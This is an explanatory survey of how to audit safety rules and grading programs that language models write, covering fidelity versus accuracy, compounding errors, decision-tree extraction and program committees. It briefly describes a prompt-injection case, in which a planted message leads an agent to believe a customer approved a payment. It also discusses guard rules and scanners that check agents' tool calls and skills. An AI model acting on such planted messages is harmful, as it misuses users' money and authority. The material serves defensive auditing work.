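# Auditing deterministic safety rules written by language models

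## How a model's judgement becomes a fixed rule, and where errors enter

A deterministic safety rule always gives the same verdict for the same input. Examples include malware signatures, code checkers, spam filters and limits on what a program may do. People used to write nearly all of these rules by hand, but large language models now write some of them. The model reads a policy or a set of examples and writes the rule, which then runs without the model. Auditing such a rule means finding out how often its verdicts are wrong, and why, before anyone relies on it.

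*NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) used a language model, gemma-4-26B, to turn a simulated airline's policy into rules that check a customer-service agent's calls before they reach the booking system. The airline comes from a benchmark for AI agents, which are models that act through software tools. The policy sentence "Basic economy flights cannot be modified" became rule AIR-AUTO-FBD-03, which blocks every call to the function that updates a reservation's flights if the reservation is in basic economy.

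This rule is too broad, although it seems to match the sentence it was written from. The function it blocks also changes the cabin, and another clause lets basic-economy passengers change cabin if they keep their flights. In a sample of blocked calls, all 15 that this rule refused were attempts to change only the cabin. Four were counted as false refusals. For the other 11, a model acting as judge found other grounds for refusing, such as the payment method. A hand-written set of reference rules contained the same over-broad rule, so comparing the two sets did not reveal the error.

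The most obvious reason to use a fixed rule instead of having a model judge each case is that it saves time and money. The airline rules take about three microseconds per decision. When Yu and colleagues had a language model check the agent's calls instead, 250 simulated conversations needed 347 extra model calls and took 74% longer. *From Stochastic Answers to Verifiable Reasoning* (2026), which uses model-written Python functions to assess company founders, notes that the total cost of model calls is the same for 100,000 founders as for 1,000. The functions also give identical outputs on every run, and a person can read and change the code behind an odd verdict.

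Text in the input also cannot override a rule. An agent that reads a planted message may wrongly conclude that the customer has approved a payment. The airline rules take their facts only from real tool results and the customer's own messages, so the agent's mistake does not affect their decisions. However, anyone who can falsify the data a rule reads can still cause it to make the wrong decision.

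### The chain from harm to verdict

Someone first has to describe the harm in words or examples, and errors can enter at this step. A policy can omit a harm or permit it by accident, and examples can carry wrong labels. *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (Yang, Ying and colleagues, 2026) studied scanners for malicious "skills", the downloadable packages of instructions and code that extend AI agents. One dataset listed 157 skills as malicious. The researchers reviewed them, confirmed 95 as malicious, found 34 benign, and judged the rest risky or unclear. A rule that reproduced the original labels perfectly would have blocked the 34 benign skills.

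The model then reads the policy or the examples, and can misread them. In *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs*, Habib, Zhang and Haider (2026) gave a model 714 sentences about who may do what in a health-record system, a course-registration system and a conference system. The model filled in a template for each sentence, and ordinary code turned the templates into access rules. The researchers compared the results with the sentences, with help from a model, and judged 95.7% faithful. Of the 31 errors, 18 recorded a permission or duty as a statement that one thing contains another, seven gave a duty the wrong trigger, and four dropped a condition.

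Further errors enter when the model's reading of a policy becomes a rule, a step that the same study separates from the reading itself. The template can hold a condition such as "after registration closes", but the enforcement engine's language cannot express it, so 98 of 715 permissions (13.7%) came out broader than the policy, regardless of how well the model had read the sentence. A stricter version left out conditional permissions so that other software could check them, and it refused 23 test requests that the looser version had granted.

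*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) warns that a model writing formal rules directly may omit a clause, add a rule the source text does not support, or misrepresent a condition. An omitted clause leaves a coverage gap, meaning a requirement or kind of harm that no rule addresses. Such gaps are hard to spot by reading the rules, because a missing rule leaves no text to check. They can also be large. The fixed rules of ClawHub, a public site for sharing skills, missed 820 of the 886 malicious skills that Yang and colleagues tested, and they attributed 628 of those misses to coverage gaps.

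Errors can enter last through the data that the rule receives when it runs. If a field is missing, the result depends on how the author phrased the rule. In the airline system, a rule that forbids an action under some condition allows the action when the relevant fact is missing, while a rule that requires a condition blocks it. The data can also take a form that the rules do not cover. One scanner's fixed rules caught 7.5% of the malicious skills in a dataset where the harm is expressed in plain language instead of code. With a language model added, the scanner caught 96.8%.

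Executing a rule correctly does not fix errors made in writing it. *ToolGuardian* (2026), which describes a rule system for agents' tool calls, states that "determinism is not the same as correctness." Habib and colleagues loaded their rules into a reference engine from the US standards institute NIST and sent it 390 access requests. The engine gave the expected answer every time, but they had worked out those answers from the compiled rules, so the test could not expose a misread policy.

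### Fidelity, accuracy and the two kinds of mistake

The source model is the one whose judgements or reading of a text the rule should capture. Fidelity is the share of inputs on which the rule and the source model give the same verdict. Accuracy is the share of inputs on which the rule's verdict is correct, whether or not it matches the source model's.

Ozaki, Confalonieri and colleagues (2024), in *Extracting PAC Decision Trees from Black Box Binary Classifiers*, define fidelity both as a count over a set of examples and as a probability. The probability that the rule and the model agree is one minus the probability that exactly one of them flags an input. A fidelity figure therefore applies to a particular stream of inputs, and the same rule and model can agree more or less often when the traffic changes.

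A miss, or false negative, is a harmful input that the rule lets through. A false alarm, or false positive, is a harmless input that it flags or blocks. Recall is the share of harmful inputs that the rule catches, and precision is the share of flagged inputs that are harmful. The two can differ widely. ClawHub's rules flagged none of 591 benign skills, so their precision was 100%, but they caught only 66 of 886 malicious ones, a recall of 7.4%.

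A copy's fidelity to the original model can rise while its accuracy falls. *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (2021) examined neural networks trained to copy other networks. In one experiment, where the copy and the original had the same design, adding generated images to the training set increased their agreement but lowered the copy's accuracy on test images. In the experiments of *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025), agreement always stayed below 100%. Those copies were networks rather than readable rules, but the distinction between fidelity and accuracy applies to rules too.

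### How errors add up

When verdicts are yes or no, a rule can err in only two ways. It can agree with the model when the model is wrong, which is an inherited error, or disagree when the model is right, which is a translation error. If the rule disagrees with the model when the model is wrong, the rule must be right, because there are only two possible verdicts.

Let *m* be the model's error rate, *d* the rate of disagreement, and *b* the rate at which both occur together, so that the model is wrong and the rule departs from it. Inherited errors then make up *m* − *b* of all inputs, and translation errors *d* − *b*. Adding them gives the rule's error rate, *r*:

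*r* = *m* + *d* − 2*b*

The last term counts the model's mistakes that the rule happens to correct. *Detecting Errors and Estimating Accuracy on Unlabeled Data with Self-training Ensembles* (2021) derives an equivalent relation and illustrates it with four inputs. Two classifiers each get two of the four wrong, and they agree on two, so agreement and accuracy are both 50%. The two figures match only because the classifiers have exactly one mistake in common.

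Suppose that 100 of 1,000 items are harmful. The source model misses 10 of them and wrongly flags 20 harmless items. A rule written from the model's judgements matches them on 97% of items, and the 30 items where they differ are all harmful ones that the model flagged.

| | Source model | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful items caught | 90 | 60 |
| Harmful items missed | 10 | 40 |
| Harmless items flagged | 20 | 20 |
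| Harmless items passed | 880 | 880 |
| Recall | 90% | 60% |
| Precision | 82% | 75% |
| Accuracy | 97% | 94% |

Here *m* and *d* are both 3% and *b* is zero, so the rule's error rate is 6%. Of its 60 errors, 30 are inherited (10 misses and 20 false alarms) and 30 are translation errors, all of them misses. Recall has fallen from 90% to 60%, even though fidelity is 97%. If the 30 disagreements had fallen on the model's 30 mistakes instead, *b* would have been 3% and the rule would have made no errors, with the same fidelity.

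Turning a model's judgement into a rule can reduce recall more when harmful inputs are rare. The reduction can be as large as the disagreement rate divided by the share of inputs that are harmful. In the example, that is 3% divided by 10%, or 30 percentage points. If one input in 1,000 is harmful, a rule with 99.9% fidelity to the model may miss every harmful input. Even in the example, a rule that never flagged anything would agree with the model on 890 of 1,000 items.

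A simple precaution is to measure agreement separately on the items that the model flagged. In the example, the model flags 110 items and the rule flags 80 of them, so agreement on those items is only 73%. This figure reveals the problem without anyone having to label items.

Inherited errors are harder to find because the rule and its source model agree on those inputs, so someone has to establish the right answer independently. Sorting inherited errors from translation errors can also take work. To learn whether the airline rule's false refusals were inherited, an auditor would have to give gemma-4-26B the cabin-only requests along with the whole policy. The errors were inherited if the model also refused those requests, and arose in translation if it allowed them.

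Asking a second model for the right answer is probably a weak check. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) compared automatic graders on material such as essays and chatbot replies. One of these was Jev, a classifier that returns probabilities without written reasoning. On the errors Jev made most confidently, language models gave the same wrong answer 96.0% of the time, compared with the 50.3% expected if their errors were independent. Grading essays is quite different from spotting malware, so the exact figure may not transfer, but the result suggests that agreement between two models is weak evidence that their answer is right.

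### How a random error becomes permanent

Some of a model's errors vary from run to run. A common remedy is to set the model's temperature to zero, which makes its output less random. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) tested this on two models used as judges and found that the share of verdicts that changed fell from about 13% to 2.8% for one and from about 14% to 7.9% for the other. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) ran four judges ten times each at temperature zero, with the model version held fixed, and between 0.13% and 9.7% of verdicts still flipped, depending on the judge.

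A scanner's overall score can stay stable between runs even when many of its individual verdicts change. Yang and colleagues ran one model-based scanner three times over the same set of skills. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, barely moved (0.617, with a standard deviation of 0.016), but 42.2% of the skills received different verdicts in different runs.

A rule written by a model applies the judgement from one run to every later case. Suppose a model misjudges a certain kind of harmful input one time in ten, independently on each run. If it judges 50 such inputs separately, it will miss about five. A rule written from a single run has a 90% chance of missing none and a 10% chance of missing all 50. The expected number of misses is the same, but a bad rule gives its users no protection against that kind of harm, and anyone who discovers the error can exploit it repeatedly.

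In Yu and colleagues' test with a travel assistant, the compiled rule for creating calendar events was weaker than the policy clause it came from, and it let one harmful action through. A separate extraction from the same policy had produced a stricter rule that blocks that action.

Repeating the extraction and taking a vote helps with such errors. Yu and colleagues ran their extraction five times and kept the rules that a majority of runs produced. If each run independently has a one-in-ten chance of misreading, the majority of five runs will be wrong less than 1% of the time.

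Voting cannot correct a misreading that the model makes every time. *Confidently Wrong* (Simpson, Kozak and Doake, 2026) tested models on eligibility rules with nested exceptions, of the form "required unless B applies, unless C overrides B". (Their company, Aethis, develops a deterministic engine for such rules, so it has a stake in the result.) In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 failed seven of 68 scenarios about a fictional spacecraft-certification law. It then failed all 70 reruns, ten for each of those seven scenarios. By April, most of the failures had disappeared, although the model name was the same and no version change had been announced. A rule that copied the model's March answers would still contain all seven errors, because improving a model does not change the rules already written from it.

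## Decision trees extracted from opaque models

Researchers were turning opaque models into fixed rules, often decision trees, long before language models could write such rules. A decision tree is a branching series of tests, such as whether a patient is over 50. Each path through the tests ends in a verdict, so it works as an if-then rule. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), a survey, lists TREPAN, which Craven and Shavlik published in 1995, among the early programs that extracted trees from neural networks. Researchers first measured fidelity, which is how often a tree agrees with its model, in this line of work, because a tree that stands in for a model is of little use if its fidelity is unknown.

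The extraction studies from 2017 to 2024 described below copied random forests, small neural networks and early language models, so their fidelity figures are a poor guide to how much of a current system's behavior a tree could capture. The ways a fidelity figure can mislead have not changed.

Newer methods can copy some models exactly. According to the survey, Vidal and Schiffer (2020) showed how to turn a random forest, which takes a vote among many trees, into a single tree that gives the same prediction for every possible input. This works because a random forest already consists of trees. Even then, checking whether a given tree matches a given forest is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case.

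Language models can now do the extraction themselves. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026), a language model wrote simple approximations of 32 clinical models that it could only query. Its approximations were closer to the originals than an analyst's for 28 of the models, and were least close for neural networks. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) found a similar limit for ordinary decision trees, whose fidelity levelled off or fell once a network had more than two or three layers, even when the tree only had to imitate the network near a single input.

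### How the extraction works

The method of Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017), in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, needs no access to the inside of the model, only the ability to run it on chosen inputs. One of their test cases was a random forest that predicted diabetes risk from medical records. The extraction goes as follows:

1. Fit a probability distribution to the real inputs, so that a program can generate artificial patients who resemble the real ones.
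2. Start with a tree that has no tests and always gives the model's most common verdict.
3. For each end point of the tree (a "leaf"), generate new inputs that satisfy all the tests on the path to it.
4. Run the model on these inputs and record its verdicts.
5. Find the feature and threshold that best separate the model's verdicts at each leaf, and split the leaf where this helps most.
6. Repeat from step 3 until the tree reaches a chosen size or no split improves it.

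Step 5 ranks tests by how much they reduce impurity. The impurity of a leaf is one minus the sum of the squared shares of each verdict. If the model flags half of the inputs at a leaf, the impurity is 1 − (0.5² + 0.5²) = 0.5. Suppose a test splits them into two halves, one with 90% flagged and the other with 10%. Each half has an impurity of 0.18, so the test reduces impurity by 0.32. The algorithm multiplies this reduction by the probability that an input reaches the leaf, so it prioritizes leaves that more inputs reach.

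Generating new inputs matters because an ordinary tree runs out of data as it grows. The diabetes forest had 404 training patients. After five even splits, each branch would have about 13 left, and a threshold chosen to separate so few patients may reflect coincidence, a problem called overfitting. An older method, born-again trees, also generated artificial inputs, but it drew them from the whole distribution and discarded those that did not reach the branch. If one input in 1,000 reaches a branch, that method needs about a million draws to get 1,000 useful ones. Bastani and colleagues sample directly from the part of the distribution that reaches the branch, so they can use as many examples for a deep split as for a shallow one. For diabetes, they used 1,000 per split.

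They compared their trees with those of CART, the standard tree-growing algorithm. To measure fidelity in yes-or-no tasks they treated the model's verdicts as the right answers and computed the F1 score. These are their results for three medical datasets:

| Dataset | Source model | Model's F1 against the truth | Fidelity of extracted tree (F1) | Fidelity of CART tree (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
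| Breast cancer | Random forest | 0.966 | 0.957 | 0.945 |
| Breast cancer | Neural network | 0.951 | 0.956 | 0.949 |
| Dermatology | Random forest | 0.994 | 0.970 | 0.967 |
| Dermatology | Neural network | 0.988 | 0.997 | 0.964 |
| Prostate cancer | Random forest | 0.749 | 0.900 | 0.818 |
| Prostate cancer | Neural network | 0.723 | 0.842 | 0.820 |

The extracted trees also beat CART in the other six comparisons, which covered numerical predictions and control tasks, but several of the margins are small. The widest margin in the table comes from a dataset of only 97 patients. In the prostate rows, a tree matches its source model better than that model matches the truth. The diabetes forest was weaker still, with an F1 score of 0.24 against the actual diagnoses, so even a perfect copy would have been a poor predictor.

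Bastani and colleagues prove that, as the number of samples grows, their tree converges to the one the same procedure would build with unlimited data. That tree may still be too small to match the model. Convergence was also slow. When they extracted ten trees from the diabetes forest with 20,000 samples per split, two trees shared 67% of their tests on average, compared with 25% for the born-again method. Extracting a tree twice from one model may therefore produce two noticeably different sets of rules.

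Reading a tree can expose faults the model learned from its data. The diabetes tree rated patients over 50 with high cholesterol as low risk if they had certain unrelated diagnoses, such as a fungal nail infection. A physician suggested that these patients had probably seen a doctor recently and received advice on prevention. The forest had the same pattern, so using it to allocate preventive care would have withdrawn care from people who needed it. None of these diagnoses was among the forest's 40 most influential features, so a ranking of features would not have revealed the problem.

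The form of the rules affects how well people can read them. In a test with 46 graduate students, 91% correctly answered a question about which conditions applied to a certain group of patients when they used the decision tree. When they used a list of if-then-else rules, 65% answered the corresponding question correctly.

### Groups hidden in the average

Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, measured fidelity separately for groups defined by sex or race, rather than as a single figure for all inputs. They used four datasets to predict whether an adult has a high income (48,842 people), a law student passes the bar exam (20,427), a patient dies in intensive care (21,139) or a defendant reoffends (6,150). They trained a logistic regression and a small neural network on each dataset, then copied each model twice, once with a small decision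 tree and once with a generalized additive model, which adds up a separate curve for each feature. None of the models received sex or race as an input.

The gaps were widest for copies of the neural network trained on the law-school data. For the worst-served racial group, fidelity was 13.5 percentage points below the overall figure with the additive model and 11.5 points below with the tree. The overall scores still looked good, at 93.2% and 91.1%. The gaps cannot be subtracted from these scores, which use a different scale, the chance that the copy ranks a student whom the network passed above one whom it failed. On the other three datasets, no group fell more than 1.5 points below the overall figure. The law-school data had five groups instead of two, and 95% of the students passed, which left few failures to learn from.

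A tree can have high overall fidelity and still disagree often with its source model on a small group of inputs. For a safety rule, that group might be one kind of malware, or emails in one language. Suppose the group makes up 5% of inputs, and the tree agrees with the model on 57% of the group and 97% of other inputs. Overall fidelity is still 95%. It would also be 95% if the tree disagreed with the model on every input in the group and on no others.

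A copy can also treat groups unequally when the source model does not. Balagopalan and colleagues prove that copying a model changes the gap between two groups' rates of positive verdicts by the difference between the copy's average signed errors for those groups. For example, if a model passes 90% of both groups and its copy passes 88% of one and 84% of the other, copying has created a four-point gap.

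Obvious remedies had mixed results. Oversampling the smaller groups when training the tree did not reliably narrow the gaps, and in one intensive-care test it widened them substantially. Retraining the law-school network to treat racial groups more equally cut the tree's average gap between groups from 7.4 points to 0.8, but raised the gap on the ranking measure from 5.8 to 7.0.

An auditor can check a tree's fidelity at each leaf as well as on average. *ReasonX* (2026), a tool for querying decision trees, estimates the fidelity of each leaf, meaning the probability that the source model would return the same verdict there. These estimates can reveal a low-fidelity path even if nobody has named the affected group in advance. They can still miss a group whose members are spread over many leaves, so known groups also need their own fidelity estimates.

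### What a sampling guarantee covers

Testing a tree on a sample of inputs doesn't establish how well it matches the model on other inputs. Ozaki and colleagues used the "probably approximately correct" framework, which uses the number of samples to guarantee how closely the tree is likely to match the model. They extracted trees from four early language models of the BERT family, which fill in missing words. The models had to complete sentences of the form "[blank] was born after 1970 in Africa and is a singer" with "he" or "she".

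Let *ε* be the largest acceptable rate of disagreement, *δ* the acceptable chance that the guarantee fails, and *H* the number of different trees that the algorithm could produce. A tree that disagrees with the model on more than a share *ε* of inputs has at most a (1 − *ε*)^*m* chance of matching it on *m* random samples. Multiplying by *H* limits the chance that any such tree passes. In its standard form, the number of samples required is therefore:

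*m* ≥ (ln *H* + ln(1/*δ*)) / *ε*

Ozaki and colleagues set *ε* at 0.2 and *δ* at 0.1. They described each sentence with 22 yes-or-no features and counted the possible trees with three tests as 3²², or about 31 billion. The natural logarithm of 3²² is 24.2 and that of 1/*δ* is 2.3, so the formula requires 133 samples. Their own variant gives 124. Both are enough, since an exact calculation with the same count of trees gives 119. If a three-test tree matches the model on every sample, then with at least 90% confidence it matches on at least 80% of all inputs from the same source.

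Extra confidence is cheap, and extra fidelity is expensive:

| Guaranteed fidelity | Confidence | Samples, all matched |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 90% | 133 |
| 80% | 99.9% | 156 |
| 99% | 90% | 2,648 |
| 99.9% | 90% | 26,473 |

The guarantee applies only if the algorithm finds a tree that fits the samples. In the experiments, three tests were too few for a perfect match. Of the sizes tried, only trees with 18 tests matched every sample for all four models, and those needed 321 samples under the researchers' formula. Their theorem also allows some mismatches if the sample is larger. A three-test tree with up to ten mismatches needs 277 samples.

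An 80% guarantee would be far too weak for most safety rules, since the remaining 20% could include every harmful input.

The guarantee also covers only inputs drawn from the same distribution as the samples. Here those inputs are the 360 sentences that one template produces from five birth periods, nine locations and eight occupations. The researchers could have run all 360 through each model and measured fidelity exactly. The bound is more useful for real traffic, which nobody can list in full, but it no longer holds when the traffic changes. It also doesn't protect against someone who deliberately picks inputs on which the tree and the model differ.

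The guarantee also does not cover the source model's own bias. The rule that predicts "she" for nurses made up half of the common rules in the extracted trees. Others predicted "he" for industrialists, footballers and boxers. The sentences give no information about the person's sex, so these rules reproduce stereotypes. A tree with 100% fidelity would reproduce all of them, because the calculation only compares the tree with the model.

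### Same verdict, different reasons

Two models can agree on verdicts while relying on different features. Bonasera and Carrizosa (2024), in *A Unified Approach to Extract Interpretable Rules from Tree Ensembles*, distinguish external fidelity (agreement on verdicts) from internal fidelity (agreement on how the verdict is reached). They extracted up to four rules from forests of 500 small trees, on 14 datasets. SIRUS, the method with the best external fidelity, disagreed with the forest on 5.4% of inputs, but its rules represented only 6.4% of the forest's trees. The paper's own method represented 35.5% of the trees and disagreed on 10.7% of inputs. The contrast depends partly on the measure, because SIRUS was slightly better than the paper's method at identifying the features that mattered most to the forest.

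*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) criticizes an analysis of COMPAS, a proprietary tool that predicts reoffending. The news organization ProPublica approximated COMPAS with a linear model and concluded that COMPAS relied on the same features as the approximation. The paper argues that the approximation did not justify this conclusion. Even if the two models had given nearly identical verdicts, they could have relied on different features.

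*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compared models that made identical predictions and found that they gave weight to different features in more than a third of cases. Tree-based and linear models differed systematically. For one defendant whom both rated high-risk, the tree-based model relied mainly on prior convictions and the linear model on age.

Language models show a similar pattern. In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) gave eleven models 3,270 yes-or-no questions about short passages, then measured how much deleting each sentence shifted a model's answer. For the median pair of models, one model's confidence in its answers accounted for 72% of the variation in the other's, but the effects of deletions on one model accounted for only 45% of the variation in their effects on the other. Part of the agreement on answers arose because both models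 knew the right one. On questions that both models answered correctly, the effects of deletions agreed more closely than confidence did.

If a tree and the model it replaces reach the same verdicts for different reasons, their verdicts can differ when conditions change. Bastani and colleagues also extracted a tree from a program that balances a pole on a moving cart. The simulation always began from a similar position, so the cart's position and speed were closely correlated, and a controller could use either one. A tree that tested position would agree with a model that used speed until someone started the cart elsewhere.

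### When the tree is more accurate than the model

Bonasera and Carrizosa note that a tree that explains a model should be judged by its fidelity, and a tree that replaces the model by its accuracy. Low fidelity may therefore be harmless in a replacement tree that is right more often than the model. A less faithful tree can be a better rule, because some of its disagreements with the model correct the model's errors.

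Ceder, Freitag and Åkesson (2026), in *Teaching a Tree to Recover*, had a language model, GPT-6 Luna, advise a simulated warehouse robot that kept getting stuck, and built a decision tree from the model's advice. Without consulting the model, the tree handled an average of 18.3 out of 20 new layouts correctly, compared with 16.3 for the model on its own. Speed may explain part of the difference, since the tree's decisions took effect after one control cycle and the model's after about eight.

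Despite its higher score, the tree still reproduced an error from the model. It had learned from the model to wait whenever a moving obstacle blocked the route. This usually seemed to work, because pedestrians walk on, but the robot also kept waiting behind obstacles that had broken down and would never move. The researchers found the fault by replaying recorded runs with individual decisions removed. Ten of the waits were unnecessary or harmful and none were needed, so the system retired the rule.

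Without this check, the system correctly handled an average of 194 of the 200 training layouts, compared with 198 for the full method. On the 20 new layouts, its trees scored 18, almost the same as the full method, so the small test would not have revealed the inherited error. In a further experiment, the language model taught the retired rule again in two of nine runs.

A copy can be more accurate than the original model on some inputs and less accurate on others. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, trained a neural network on house prices in middle-income areas and copied it with a linear model. The copy predicted prices less accurately than the network in those areas but more accurately in the richest ones. It matched the network's predictions about equally well in both, so measuring its fidelity would not have revealed the reversal. A copy can also be less accurate than a similar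 model trained directly on the data. On medical insurance costs, a linear copy accounted for 92% of the variation in the network's predictions but only 67% of the variation in actual costs, compared with 78% for a linear model trained on the costs themselves.

A safety rule's overall accuracy can rise even as it catches fewer harmful inputs. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 inputs are harmful, and that a model misses 10 of them and raises 60 false alarms. An extracted tree that misses 30 and raises 10 false alarms is more accurate, at 96% against 93%, but it lets through three times as many harmful inputs.

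The objection therefore holds only if someone has measured the tree's misses and false alarms separately, against independently checked answers, on the kind of inputs it will receive. These measurements matter more when the tree has low fidelity to the source model, because earlier tests of that model are then a poor guide to the tree's behavior.

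## Programs written to replace a model judge

Developers often use a language model as a judge, to decide which of two chatbot answers is better or whether a document answers a search query. This can be expensive. One team spent about $4,000 to have GPT-4 make 100,000 judgements. A cheaper option is to have a model write grading programs once and then run them on every answer or document.

These programs grade quality rather than block harm, but they also convert a model's judgement into a fixed rule. They are based on the model's own account of how it would judge, which may not match how it actually judges, whereas extracted decision trees are fitted to the model's verdicts.

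### PAJAMA's committee of programs

*Time To Impeach LLM-as-a-Judge* (Huang, Vishwakarma and Sala, 2025) introduced PAJAMA, a system for which GPT-4o wrote 52 Python programs. The programs cover six criteria: structure, relevance, readability, bias, factuality and safety. Structure programs count things like headings, list items and linking words such as "therefore". One relevance program measures how much vocabulary the question and the answer share.

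The safety program instead passes the text to a small neural network trained to detect hate speech and returns the resulting probability. The code is short and readable, but it reveals little about which answers the program would mark down. The program also covers only part of what "safety" means, since a polite answer that contains dangerous instructions may include no hate speech.

Each program scores both answers and votes for the one with the higher score. PAJAMA then combines the votes using weak supervision, a family of methods for merging unreliable labels when the correct labels are unknown. These methods estimate each program's reliability from how often it agrees with the others.

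The simplest version, which *Fast and Three-rious* (2020) describes, needs three programs. Let *a* be a program's accuracy rescaled so that 1 means always right and 0 means guessing (twice the accuracy, minus one). Let *c*₁₂ be the share of items on which programs 1 and 2 agree, minus the share on which they disagree. If their errors are independent, *c*₁₂ = *a*₁*a*₂. The same holds for the other two pairs, which gives three equations with three unknowns. If the programs do better than guessing, the solution for the first is:

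*a*₁ = √(*c*₁₂ *c*₁₃ / *c*₂₃)

Suppose programs 1 and 2 agree on 74% of items, 1 and 3 on 66%, and 2 and 3 on 62%. The values of *c* are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24, so *a*₁ is 0.8 and program 1 is right 90% of the time. The same calculation gives 80% for program 2 and 70% for program 3. The best way to combine such votes is to weight each by the logarithm of the program's odds of being right, here 2.20, 1.39 and 0.85. The two weaker programs together can therefore narrowly outvote the strongest. PAJAMA's software fits weights for all 52 programs at once, and on the Prometheus dataset this was 5.2 percentage points more accurate than a simple majority vote.

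### When the votes are wrong together

This calculation estimates accuracy from agreement, which is only safe if the programs make their mistakes independently. Three copies of one program always agree, so their estimated accuracy is 100% even if the program is no more accurate than chance.

Bach, He and colleagues (2017), in *Learning the Structure of Generative Models without Labeled Data*, added copies of a random voter to a set of rules for finding chemicals that cause diseases. The more copies they added, the more confident the standard method became that the random votes were accurate. Software can look for related rules and discount them, which improved results in all three of their applications. However, Rühling Cachay, Boecking and Dubrawski (2021), in *Dependency Structure Misspecification in Multi-Source Weak Supervision Models*, found that modelling too many relationships between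 rules can also cause substantial errors, even when those relationships seem sensible.

Results from a newer version of PAJAMA suggest that the programs often fail on the same items. In *Codifying the Judge*, Huang, Qiu and Sala (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 write 80 programs based on ten criteria. Across five datasets, a single randomly chosen program was right 62% of the time on average, while 20 programs together were right 71.1% of the time and 50 programs 71.4%. If 50 programs were each right 62% of the time and erred independently, a majority vote would be right about 96% of the time. The comparison is rough, because accuracy varies between programs and datasets and some of the labels are doubtful. The same model wrote all the programs, and most of them measure surface features, so many of them could wrongly favor the same fluent, well-organized but false answer.

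Asking for different kinds of program helps. When Huang and colleagues removed the ten criteria from the instructions, the model wrote more repetitive programs, and accuracy on one dataset fell from 81% to 67%.

The committee averaged 78.1% with the best programs selected for each dataset, compared with 87.7% for GPT-4.1 as a judge. Two of the five datasets used GPT-4's verdicts as the right answers, so those scores measure agreement with GPT-4. On MultiPref, where people supplied the answers, the programs scored 72.2%, GPT-4.1 scored 75.6% and GPT-5 scored 68.4%.

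### Which biases the programs dropped

Model judges can be swayed by factors unrelated to quality. In 2025, Huang and colleagues swapped the order of two answers, or altered one, and recorded how often the verdict stayed the same and how often the altered answer won. The table compares PAJAMA with Qwen2.5-14B, a small open model used as a judge.

| Change | Same verdict, PAJAMA | Same verdict, Qwen | Altered answer wins, PAJAMA | Altered answer wins, Qwen |
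|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order swapped | 86% | 53% | – | – |
| Gendered wording | 56% | 43% | 15% | 5% |
| Richer formatting | 58% | 53% | 27% | 46% |
| Unsupported citations | 58% | 44% | 3% | 81% |

The programs were much less sensitive to order, as one would expect, since each scores the two answers separately. The remaining 14% of changed verdicts probably occurred because a tie counted as a vote for the second answer. In the 2026 version, programs abstain when the scores are close, and swapping the order changed no verdicts.

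The result for citations is harder to interpret. Adding citations changed 42% of verdicts, probably because the programs marked answers down for the added text. The paper attributes the result to the programs giving citations no extra weight, but if they had ignored citations, adding them would have changed no verdicts.

Other biases can enter through the instructions. Under the 2026 criteria, the model was to reward numbered lists, bullet points and headers where appropriate. Adding rich formatting changed 23% of the committee's verdicts, a larger share than for any of the nine model judges in the same test.

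Because the programs are readable, people can edit them. Huang and colleagues had a coding agent remove the bonuses for formatting, which cut the share of changed verdicts from 23% to 14%. However, the formatted answer's win rate rose slightly, from 49% to 53%. The agent's instructions also described how the test's answers had been altered, so the result is weak evidence about biases that nobody has named.

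### Reward models trained on the programs' labels

A reward model learns from labelled pairs to score answers, and developers use its scores to train other models. Mistakes in the labels can therefore affect models whose answers the grading programs never grade.

In the 2025 study, the programs cost about five cents to write, whereas labelling each dataset with GPT-4o would have cost an estimated $133 to $300. Huang and colleagues used three datasets to train reward models on the programs' labels and on labels from GPT models, then tested them on three categories of RewardBench, a standard benchmark. The programs' labels gave worse results in seven of the nine comparisons. On reasoning, models trained on the programs' labels scored 60%, 46% and 59%, compared with 82%, 74% and 80% for those trained on GPT labels. The programs' labels did better twice, both times in the "Chat Hard" category,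 but in one of those cases both scores (40.6% and 38.4%) were below the 50% expected from guessing. The paper also reports safety results for one dataset, where training on the programs' labels left the model 2.7% worse than before training.

The 2026 version did better. Its labels beat GPT-4's on average on both datasets tested, by 3.6 and 4.1 points, and in the safety category. But on the benchmark's pairs about refusing dangerous requests, the two reward models chose correctly only 52% and 50% of the time, about the same as guessing.

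### ExecJudges: programs for one search topic

*Can Programs Replace LLM Judges?* (Agichtein, Dhole and colleagues, 2026) presents ExecJudges, a system that grades how relevant documents are to a query. It uses programs written separately for each search topic instead of one set for all topics. The paper tests the system on seven collections from TREC, a series of search evaluations in which NIST assessors grade documents by hand.

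For each topic, Claude Opus 5.5 receives the query, the official grading guidelines, a few graded examples from other topics and five ungraded passages from this one. It writes three programs independently. Each program checks whether a web passage is on the subject, contains some of the answer, contains the exact answer, and is mainly about the query. A fixed formula turns these four yes-or-no results into a grade from 0 to 3, and the system averages the three programs' grades and rounds down.

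For the query "when was the salvation army founded", one program looks for the organization's name and a sentence about its founding that contains 1865 or 1878. The model wrote these years into the code, so if they had been wrong, the program would have checked every passage against the wrong years.

The next table shows agreement with NIST's assessors, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The model judge is Claude Sonnet 5.5. In the last two columns, both methods also received 16 human grades per topic.

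| Collection | Programs | Model judge | Programs, 16 grades | Model judge, 16 grades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web passages 2019 | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Web passages 2020 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.53 |
| Web passages 2021 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| Web passages 2022 | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.70 | 0.59 |
| Web passages 2023 | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| Robust04 (long documents) | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.47 |
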